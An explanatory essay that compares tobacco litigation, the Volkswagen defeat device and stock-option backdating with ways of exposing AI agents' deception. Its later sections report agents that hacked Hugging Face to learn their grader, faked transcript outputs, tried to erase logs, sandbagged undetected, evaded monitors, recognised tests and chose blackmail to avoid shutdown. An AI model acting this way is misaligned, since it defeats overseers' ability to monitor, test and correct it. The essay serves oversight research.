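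### The Brown & Williamson papers

In 1994, Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, leaked about 4,000 pages from the company and its British affiliates. An anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed one set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university's library.

Brown & Williamson sued to have the papers removed. The university argued that they were already in the public domain and that scholars should be able to use them. According to the UCSF Library, the trial court ruled for the university, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal. The library put the papers in a reading room, then on a disc and eventually on its website.

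The leak changed what plaintiffs could allege. Together with congressional hearings and disclosures by the head of the FDA, it led state governments to file a series of suits. In Mississippi's suit, Jeffrey Wigand gave testimony that his confidentiality agreement would otherwise have blocked. Many lawyers thought the leaked papers were all the evidence anyone would need.

### Minnesota's 35 million pages

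Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies had beaten individual smokers in court by arguing that the smokers chose to smoke and knew the risk, an argument that works less well against a state or an insurer.

The companies offered to hand over only what they had already produced in other cases. Minnesota refused, and the companies produced far more. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and now produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and the British parent group, BAT, from none to several million. The total reached about 35 million pages.

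Minnesota needed years of motions to get the tobacco companies' documents. The companies' lawyers objected that they did not understand terms such as "addictive" and "document destruction policies". Minnesota also asked for the indexes that the companies had made of their own files. R.J. Reynolds said its own had cost $90 million. The companies first denied having any indexes that they needed to produce, then claimed that the indexes were protected as their lawyers' work. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, calculated that five lawyers reading nine million pages at a minute a page, twelve hours a day, would need nine years. He ordered the companies to hand over the objective parts of the indexes, such as dates, authors, recipients and titles, and to remove anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion. The dispute over the indexes took sixteen months and went to the US Supreme Court.

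Walburn (1999) recalls in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* that Minnesota's lawyers then read the documents one page at a time. Much of the material was useless, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. The lawyers copied 1% to 2% of what arrived at the Minneapolis warehouse, and other states used the same selection in their own suits.

The selection included a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, about a laboratory in Cologne that did much of its work for the company's American business. He wrote that staff should ship all documents to Cologne and keep them there, that they could use telephone and telex because "these will be destroyed", and that he would destroy any important letters sent to his home. When Minnesota's lawyers questioned him about it, Osdene invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

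### The 39,000 privileged documents

The companies still withheld about 39,000 documents as privileged. Minnesota's lawyers suspected these would be the most revealing, because they kept finding signs that lawyers were running the industry's science. In 1978 someone at the cigarette maker Lorillard noted that the industry had "abdicated" direction of its research to lawyers. The next year a Brown & Williamson lawyer discussed how to handle scientific reports so that they would have some protection from discovery.

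Minnesota made two arguments against the privilege claims. Privilege covers legal advice, so sending a scientific report to a lawyer does not make it privileged. The crime-fraud exception also removes privilege from communications that relate to an ongoing crime or fraud. A court can't easily apply that exception without reading the documents, which privilege is meant to prevent. Fitzpatrick first required evidence of fraud from other sources, then had a court-appointed official called a special master examine a sample of the withheld documents by category.

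On 7 March 1998, during the trial, Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to release the documents. He found evidence of crime or fraud and a pattern of abuse of the privilege. Two higher Minnesota courts declined to block the order, and so did the US Supreme Court in April, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use* reported. The companies delivered 107 boxes to Minnesota's lawyers the day the Supreme Court declined. They also gave copies to a committee of Congress, whose chairman had threatened them with contempt proceedings.

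One of the first of these papers to reach the jury was a 1969 R.J. Reynolds legal memorandum that recommended removing research files once this became necessary to defend lawsuits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense*. Others concerned the FDA, which regulates drugs but did not then regulate cigarettes. William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, wrote in 1980 that research treating nicotine as a drug could look like an admission that it was one, and that the company's lawyers would probably insist that the company do the work secretly. In a 1969 document that Walburn quotes, Dunn had agreed that cigarette smoke was a drug but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if the idea went "beyond these walls".

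This is very clear proof of intent, and nobody could have found it by analysing cigarettes. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had been just as direct in 1963, writing that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

The companies said that the ruling destroyed effective legal representation. Companies do need to talk frankly with their lawyers, and lawyers for an unpopular client have reason to worry about a court that looks inside their files. Bill Tilton, a St. Paul lawyer not involved in the case, told The Christian Science Monitor that some of the papers were simply good lawyering, but he thought others showed lawyers taking part in a plan to hide information. Sampling by category probably exposed some legitimate papers along with the incriminating ones.

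### How the archive became public

The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before it went to the jury. Minnesota was to receive about $6.1 billion over 25 years, and Blue Cross $469 million. The companies also had to keep two document depositories open to the public for ten years, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England.

Fitzpatrick had at first ruled that documents would become public only if lawyers used them as evidence. He later made more than 33 million pages public at the companies' request, leaving out trade secrets and papers still in dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data*. The companies' executives had promised Congress that they would disclose such material. Minnesota's attorney general had called the request a public relations ploy, but he welcomed the order.

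Later in 1998, the companies settled with 46 other states and agreed to put their litigation documents on websites. In 2002 the UCSF Library used about 40 million pages from these files to start a permanent online archive, and it added BAT's papers in 2008. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in a Justice Department civil suit that the leading companies had broken the federal racketeering law by misleading the public for years about the dangers of smoking. She required them to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits until 2021.

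This sequence took 45 years, from Teague's 1953 survey to the release of the last withheld papers. It required a leak, a state government willing to pay for four years of litigation, and a judge who persisted through every appeal, a combination present in few cases of deception.

### General Motors and DuPont

Smaller lawsuits have also exposed concealment. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when the ignition switch in her Chevrolet Cobalt slipped and she lost control of the car. Her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for their lawyer compared her switch with a new one and found that the internal parts differed. GM had strengthened the switch without changing its part number, which hid the difference from anyone who relied on its parts records.

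In a deposition in April 2013, the GM engineer responsible for the switch denied approving any change. Company records that came out later showed that he had signed off on one in 2006. GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 on confidential terms. The suit had revealed the changed switch to GM's own lawyers, but the public did not learn of it until GM began its recall in February 2014.

Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, sued the chemical company DuPont in 1999 because his cattle were dying beside one of its landfills. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, noticed a reference to PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon, and obtained a court order for the company's records on it. The records, more than 100,000 pages, showed that DuPont had studied the chemical's toxicity for decades and had known since the 1980s that it was in local drinking water.

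Bilott sent the EPA a letter of more than 900 pages in March 2001. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving the material to the government, and the court refused. In 2004 the EPA accused the company of withholding health-risk information that it was legally required to report. DuPont settled for $16.5 million the next year without admitting liability. The EPA had the legal power to demand such information all along, but it did not know the information existed.

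### Where lawsuits fail

A plaintiff must have standing, which means a legal right to sue because the conduct injured them. If a false filing hasn't hurt anyone yet, no one has a claim, and a plaintiff who can't show which product caused an illness may lose before discovery begins. The injury must also be large enough for a lawyer to risk taking the case. Lawsuits are often much less effective at exposing documents outside the United States, because courts in countries such as Germany do not allow such broad demands for an opponent's files.

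Protective orders and settlements can keep evidence from spreading beyond the case. In the tobacco cases, confidentiality orders prevented one plaintiff's lawyers from sharing documents with the next, so each had to start again. A family may reasonably accept a settlement that seals the file, since the company will pay more for silence, but other customers keep using the product.

Companies also learn from these lawsuits to leave less evidence. An executive who has seen a colleague's memo read out in court will telephone instead of writing, and some people destroy existing documents, as Volkswagen employees did in 2015 shortly before the company admitted cheating. Courts can punish the destruction and let a jury assume that the missing documents were unfavorable to the company, but only if someone can show that the documents existed.

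### What an AI agent's files would be

An AI agent leaves a fuller record than a tobacco executive did, because it works through systems that store text. Its files would consist mostly of the three kinds of record below, which together make up the transcript. Copies of messages between agents may also survive in places the developer does not control.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
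|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Commands the agent ran and results it received | Developer, and often the customer using the agent | The agent may find a way to falsify entries |
| Messages between agents | Plans, requests and warnings | Developer, or the outside service where agents left them | Agents may use a channel nobody collects |
| Chain of thought | Reasons the agent wrote down before acting | Developer; customers usually see a summary at most | The agent may leave out what decided its action |

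An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality. It also has no lawyer and no privilege to claim. A plaintiff would have to sue the developer or the business that used the agent, and would need to show an injury. An agent that lied to its developer about a test has injured no outsider, so no private person could ask a court for the transcript. A state attorney general has more freedom to investigate, but a subpoena may not produce documents at first. OpenAI responded to California's with a letter and no documents.

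Courts can order an AI developer to hand over transcripts. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in 2025 to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, over its objection that this would harm users' privacy. A developer would also find it hard to withhold transcripts as privileged. A computer writes them in the ordinary course of business, and under the reasoning that Minnesota's lawyers used, sending a copy to the legal department would not make them privileged. An analysis that experts write for the company's lawyers would have a stronger claim to protection. A court might therefore give a plaintiff a million pages of raw transcripts but let the company withhold the summary that explains them. Minnesota fought so hard for the indexes to avoid a similar problem.

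Also, the developer may not have kept the record. Storage costs money, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores little or nothing of what their agents do. No general rule sets how long developers must keep transcripts.

Outsiders sometimes hold copies of useful records. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI's agents took over pages of a wiki, publicly accessible server logs showed a significant part of the traffic coming from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and about half the accounts had names implying a link to OpenAI. Neither fact proves who ran the agents, since anyone can pick a name or rent a server, but researchers obtained both without needing OpenAI's permission.

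### What METR could read

The review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to discovery on AI agents. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers received.

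OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the chain of thought included, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on their unauthorised message board. The agents' task was to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, which was impossible for many of them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that would count as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating to get it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task.

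An investigator of a company would value this material because it shows the conduct, the knowledge that it was forbidden and the reason for doing it. It also includes evidence of deception. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings agrees with OpenAI that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. However, in one of the worst cases found, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description.

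The agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results faked this way. In one case, the transcript shows a command that should have printed REAL, followed by the output SPOOFTEST. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they note that a good fake would be harder to find. OpenAI had concluded that no attempt to alter the logs affected the copies its graders and monitors use. The faked results qualify that conclusion, because they were in the transcripts the company supplied.

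The trick did not let an agent see anything that the transcript left out, and the agent had to set up the deception with commands that the transcript recorded. Agents tried to erase existing evidence by triggering a system reset that would have wiped their recent activity, but the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded before 13 July. A person can leave a conversation unrecorded by forgetting to write it down, but an agent has to break the recording system first.

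The investigators had less independence than Minnesota's lawyers. OpenAI set the period, and its agreement with the researchers limited them to seven questions, which did not cover its safeguards or response. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI's staff used keyword searches to select the transcripts it supplied. The researchers could ask for more but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but to protect intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 and paraphrase others. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers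 from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

They could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented outsiders from putting the model back in the same situation to see what it would do.

Most transcripts were too long for the researchers to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its account of the malicious code with the innocent description did not make clear that the act was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. Minnesota's team of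 senior lawyers was slow and expensive, but there was no reason to suspect it of sympathising with Philip Morris.

The investigators praised OpenAI for sharing so much. Its openness was unusual, but it was voluntary. The Decoder reported that METR wants developers to systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

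An agent's record includes its chain of thought, which has no real equivalent in a company, where investigators have to infer motives from what people chose to tell each other. Its value as evidence depends on whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer, and whether a reader can use it to detect misconduct, which researchers call monitorability. Researchers test these two properties separately.

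In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In a separate experiment, they trained models on tasks with a shortcut that earned full reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut nearly always, but in five of six settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

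A chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence of innocence. But the experiment used hints that a model could follow without any work. A model has less choice about what to write when it needs the text to think. METR researchers repeated the test in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models' reasoning almost always showed the decoding. A model probably has to write down some of its planning for a complicated deception, but not for a simple lie.

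The record can also become less reliable if a developer trains on it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model learning to write software often wrote plans to cheat on the tests in its reasoning. A second model that read this reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. When the researchers penalised the first model in training for thoughts about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Tobacco companies similarly responded to lawsuits by moving research out of sight.

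The agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed not to expect anyone to read their thoughts. They took great trouble to disguise their actions but not their reasoning, in which one of them wondered whether "our thoughts aren't necessarily logged". Wijk and colleagues suspect that the models had never learned to be careful in their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the agents' candour came from a training policy that OpenAI could change and that other developers need not follow.

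Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. The evidence in the following months was fairly reassuring. In December 2025 OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning catches far more misbehaviour than reading its outputs alone (Blockchain News, 2026). In March 2026 it reported that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their chains of thought, even when told to.

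GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card, which documents the model's tests, calls the overall decline in monitorability "substantial".

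OpenAI gives reasons not to overstate this. Most of the results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes down less of what it is doing would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

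Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run the same part of the network repeatedly before producing the next piece of text, so it does more of its work without writing anything. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other developers would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable.

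### Complete logs and unwritten reasons

AI agents may well be easier to expose than companies. Minnesota needed four years to obtain its documents and had to go to higher courts several times, and some of the most important conversations had never been written down. A developer already has its agents' transcripts and can search all of them overnight to compare what an agent knew with what it reported. Agents cannot talk in person, and even the ones that set up a secret message board left 70,000 messages behind.

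But companies do not always read the records they keep. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that agents were using the board to exchange notes on cheating, although the company was running all of them. The one team that saw an exchange in late May had not alerted the people who needed to know. OpenAI's newer monitoring, which covers the full transcripts of Astra and similar models, should shorten such delays.

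The more serious objection is that a complete log might leave out the reasoning that matters. How much this weakens the evidence depends on the deception. In the earlier customer records example, the action log would contradict the agent's summary even if the chain of thought were blank. Investigators could also rerun the agent with small changes, such as telling it that failed checks are acceptable, and see whether it still hid them. The log and the reruns would give them enough evidence to call it deception.

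Deliberate underperformance leaves no such trail. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly in a test of dangerous abilities when it could have answered 90%. The wrong answers in its log look the same whether or not the model knew the right ones. The chain of thought may be the only written evidence of what the model knew, and underperforming is one of the things Astra managed to do undetected. A developer could test the model on similar tasks where it has no reason to hold back and look for a gap in performance, which a search of the files would not reveal.

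## Measurements by outside researchers

Outside researchers can compare how a product behaves in two settings without documents from its maker, and often without needing permission. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road and compared the results for two of them, both Volkswagens, with laboratory measurements. Within four years Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty to three federal crimes.

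### Three diesel cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid the university about $50,000 for the work. Road tests in Europe had shown diesel cars emitting far more than their certificates allowed. Nobody involved was looking for cheating, and the ICCT expected American models to do better because they had to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog.

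According to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the researchers used a portable emissions measurement system, a set of instruments carried in the car that sample exhaust from the tailpipe. They drove five set routes in California, covering highways, city streets and hilly country roads, and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, tested two of the cars on the official cycle at its laboratory in El Monte.

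The limit for these cars was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on the official cycle | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta, 2012 | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat, 2013 | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly routes |

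The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on laboratory rollers. A worn-out part would have raised its emissions in the laboratory too. The BMW met the limit on most routes when tested with the same instruments, which made a measuring error unlikely.

The university's researchers did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, because anyone can rent a Jetta and a gas analyser's reading does not depend on who takes it. They also drove in traffic instead of following the published test, so a program written to recognise that test would not have been triggered.

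### How the software recognised the test

A computer called the engine control unit decides how much fuel to inject into a modern diesel engine and how much exhaust to feed back into it. Cutting NOx tends to produce more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in clean operation, when the rules required 120,000. In the larger 3.0-litre cars, Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi wanted to use less of the urea solution that neutralises NOx, because a bigger tank would have taken space from the boot.

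Volkswagen avoided these drawbacks by running the clean settings only during tests. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the method from the car's software. When the engine started, the program treated the drive as a test if temperatures and air pressure were in a normal range. It then checked the distance covered over time against pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a known official test. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the program switched to its road settings.

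The main American test covers 17.8 kilometres in 31 minutes. A driver at a steady 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 11 minutes, so an ordinary trip soon fell outside the pair of distance-over-time curves that the software used to recognise the test. The software in a 2014 Passat had ten such pairs. For three of them, it also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is on rollers.

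The program could safely mistake ordinary driving for a test, since the car would run clean for a while, but the car would fail if the program mistook a test for ordinary driving. General Motors had relied on the same asymmetry in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. The engine used a dirtier fuel mixture whenever the driver turned on the air conditioning, which was off during official tests at the time. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

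### Volkswagen's false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014, two months before the study came out. Their conduct over the next 18 months is unusually well documented because Volkswagen accepted an account of it as true when it signed the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* in January 2017. The agreement calls six managers below board level only Supervisors A to F.

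Engineers formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions, and three of the supervisors decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April 2014 the task force told Supervisor E, who dealt with quality and safety problems, the fines per car the company might face if regulators found out.

The California board, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen employees gave it several false reasons for the gap between laboratory and road emissions, including driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company recalled about 500,000 cars to install new software, according to a staff timeline for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015).

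Many people at Volkswagen believed these explanations, or said they did. Horn (2015), who ran the company's American business, testified to Congress that he had heard in the spring of 2014 that the cars might not comply, that the agencies could test for defeat devices, and that engineers would resolve the issue. When House members questioned him in October 2015, he said that, as he understood it, nobody in the American company had known of the cheating at the time of the recall. Engineers in Germany had written the new software.

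The recall gave regulators a way to test Volkswagen's explanations, since a working fix would lower the readings. California began testing repaired cars on 6 May 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found only limited improvement. A working repair was much harder to make, and regulators did not approve one for the oldest cars until July 2017.

In August 2015 the EPA and the California board told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. They could do this even though the measurements had not proved cheating.

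On 18 August supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the California board the next day that kept the device secret. At the meeting, an employee departed from the script and said that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. On 3 September Supervisor D formally admitted that the company had installed a defeat device, but gave the impression that he had not known about it. The EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

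So the last step depended on an employee who disobeyed instructions. The agreement does not include the employee's reasons, but by then repeated tests had ruled out most of the false explanations, and continuing to lie would have meant inventing new ones that officials could check.

The 3.0-litre cars show how much depended on the testing. In January 2015 the California board refused to certify the 2016 models with this engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff falsely confirmed this in a presentation on 24 March, and the board approved the cars the next day. The same threat to withhold certification worked in August, but in March the board accepted the company's word.

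After the September admission, the California board told all carmakers that it would add new tests to the standard cycles. California Air Resources Board (2015) reported on 2 November that these tests had found suspicious behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with the larger engine. Volkswagen denied this the same day. On 19 November Audi admitted that the 3.0-litre cars had three undisclosed devices affecting emissions, one of them a defeat device. The two companies also said that the problem covered all model years from 2009 to 2016, according to the board's *Statement from CARB on defeat devices on 3-liter VW, Audi diesel engines*.

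### What Volkswagen's engineers knew

The university's readings showed an anomaly, but proving intent took much longer. The company's admission came 16 months after the study, and the plea agreement setting out who had known what came another 16 months later. Investigators got the evidence of intent from documents and interviews with hundreds of witnesses.

The deception began in 2006, when Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel for the American market. Their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the coming NOx limits and attract enough buyers, so the team adapted Audi software to cheat the emissions tests. On 17 May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by e-mail that part of the software was pure "cycle-beating" and could not be used in the American cars in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the device to Supervisor B. At a meeting in about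 November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

Others had chances to stop the deception later. In 2012 some customers' cars developed hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the program was failing to recognise ordinary driving and leaving the cars in test mode, which strained their exhaust systems. They explained this to Supervisors A and E in separate meetings in July, using a document showing how the software worked. Each supervisor told them to destroy the document. The engineers then improved the program by adding the steering-wheel check, which Supervisor A authorised in April 2013. Volkswagen added the check to existing cars through a software update in about 2014, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

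At least a dozen people must have understood the device by then, and some had objected to it, but none is known to have told a regulator before the university's study. An employee's report in 2006 would have kept the cars off American roads. Instead, engineers with no connection to the company exposed the device.

The admission also gave employees time to destroy evidence. In the last days of August 2015, as Volkswagen prepared to tell the regulators, a company lawyer mentioned that an order to preserve documents would soon be issued and advised engineers to check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an engineering contractor to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the documents and disclosed the deletions.

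The company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion for customers and for reducing pollution. It had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States and, according to 2015 press reports, about 11 million worldwide.

### Reading the firmware

Once the method was known, researchers could look for it in the software. Contag and colleagues collected 926 firmware images, copies of the program stored in an engine control unit. Many came from a Volkswagen website for repair shops. Others came from car enthusiasts who modify their engines and trade files online. Those files included confidential documents from Bosch, which made the control units.

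The researchers wrote a program to search each firmware image for the test-recognition logic and extract its curves. The program found a potential defeat device in 406 images, spanning eight years. The researchers also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, and believed they were the first to identify it publicly. They found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code for both devices and that the carmakers had switched it on.

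The 406 images don't show what share of cars cheated, because most of the collection came from Volkswagen's brands. The search program could not have found a device of a different design, since the researchers built it around one they already understood. They could not fully verify the files from enthusiasts, although the documents matched the code.

Firmware is still better evidence of purpose than exhaust measurements. It contains curves that closely follow the official tests of several countries, and these have no obvious use except to recognise those tests, which gives some indication of what the code was for. But the code cannot show which managers knew. Bosch's documents describe the whole mechanism under the name "acoustic condition", which sounds related to engine noise, and the diagram is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page file. A regulator with the complete file in 2009 would probably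 have missed it. People knew there was something to look for because of the road tests.

### Backdated stock options

Outsiders can sometimes find an anomaly in figures that firms have already published. Economists exposed a widespread deception over executive pay this way, without contacting the companies.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 and it gives its chief executive 100,000 options. If it pretends it granted them six weeks earlier, when the price was $20, the executive gains $1 million at once. The company reports the options as if they had no built-in gain, so its accounts are false, and often its tax returns are too.

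In 1997 David Yermack, a finance professor, examined 620 option awards to the chief executives of large American companies and found that share prices tended to rise soon afterwards. He concluded that executives were arranging to receive options just before good news. Such timing was questionable, but it did not require anyone to falsify a date.

Erik Lie, another finance professor, examined nearly 6,000 awards in a 2005 paper. Prices had tended to fall before the recorded date as well as rise after it, and part of the pattern matched movements of the whole stock market. An executive might know the company's results would be good, but could hardly predict the market. Lie suggested that companies were choosing some of the dates afterwards.

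A rule change then made it possible to tell the two explanations apart. From August 2002, companies had to report option grants within two business days, which left little time to pick a favourable past date but did not stop anyone from timing a grant before good news. Lie and Randall Heron found in 2007 that the pattern was much weaker after the change, and that what remained was concentrated in the days before companies filed their reports and in reports that were late. They later estimated that 29% of companies had manipulated grants to top executives at some point between 1996 and 2005.

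Statistics of this kind can show that many dates are false without showing which ones, because any single favorable date might be luck. After the *Wall Street Journal* published calculations about named executives in 2006, regulators investigated more than 100 companies, and they needed internal records and witnesses to establish who had known about the false dates. Gregory Reyes, former chief executive of the network equipment maker Brocade, was among the few who went to trial. A jury convicted him in 2007, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and a second jury convicted him in 2010.

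### Who can test an AI agent

Volkswagen couldn't stop a university from renting a Jetta and testing its emissions, and companies that backdated stock options had filed the grant dates with the government. An AI developer has much more control over what outsiders can measure.

| What the tester gets | Counterpart at Volkswagen | Who gets it for a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the released model | A rented Jetta | Any customer, within the developer's terms |
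| A version before release, sometimes without safeguards | A car before certification | Testers whom the developer invites, including some government institutes |
| The model's weights | The firmware | The developer, or anyone if it publishes them |
| Training data and transcripts | E-mails and design files | The developer and any investigators it admits |

Customer access to a model is useful, and many published experiments on deception rely on it. But the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it between measurements, whereas a Jetta stays the same after it is tested. The terms of use may also forbid some of the tests researchers want to run, and the developer can close their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith, and more than 350 people signed an open letter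 in support.

Outsiders cannot rent an agent that a developer uses only internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, when no customer could have measured them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the closest equivalent to a rented car because researchers can examine their internals without the developer knowing. The findings may not apply to closed models, because each developer trains its models differently.

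A gas analyser measures NOx in a unit that can be compared with a legal limit, but testers of AI agents also have no instrument that detects lies. They have to build tasks in which they already know the truth, and the agent may detect that these tasks are artificial.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike Volkswagen's software, a model can recognize tests without anyone programming it to. It can learn the signs of a test from its training text, which includes descriptions of AI tests.

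In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from both, and scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better when the records showed an agent at work than when they showed a chat.

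The models in this result had been asked whether they were being tested, but models also raise the possibility themselves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. In February 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had found no flagrant misconduct in an early version. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work.

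These figures count only what models write down. The 13% leaves out cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, so the true rate could be much higher.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

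The ratio between those figures is about 8. It is only loosely comparable to the Jetta result, because the university tested the same car on rollers and on the road, while Anthropic's researchers only sorted runs by what the model wrote. Something else about a run might have led the model both to call it real and to choose blackmail.

In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training reduced how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, from 13% of tests to 0.4%. The trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it was being tested. The researchers changed this belief directly by editing the reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed such remarks and rarer when they added them. The training had probably made the model better behaved, but part of the improvement came from its recognising the test.

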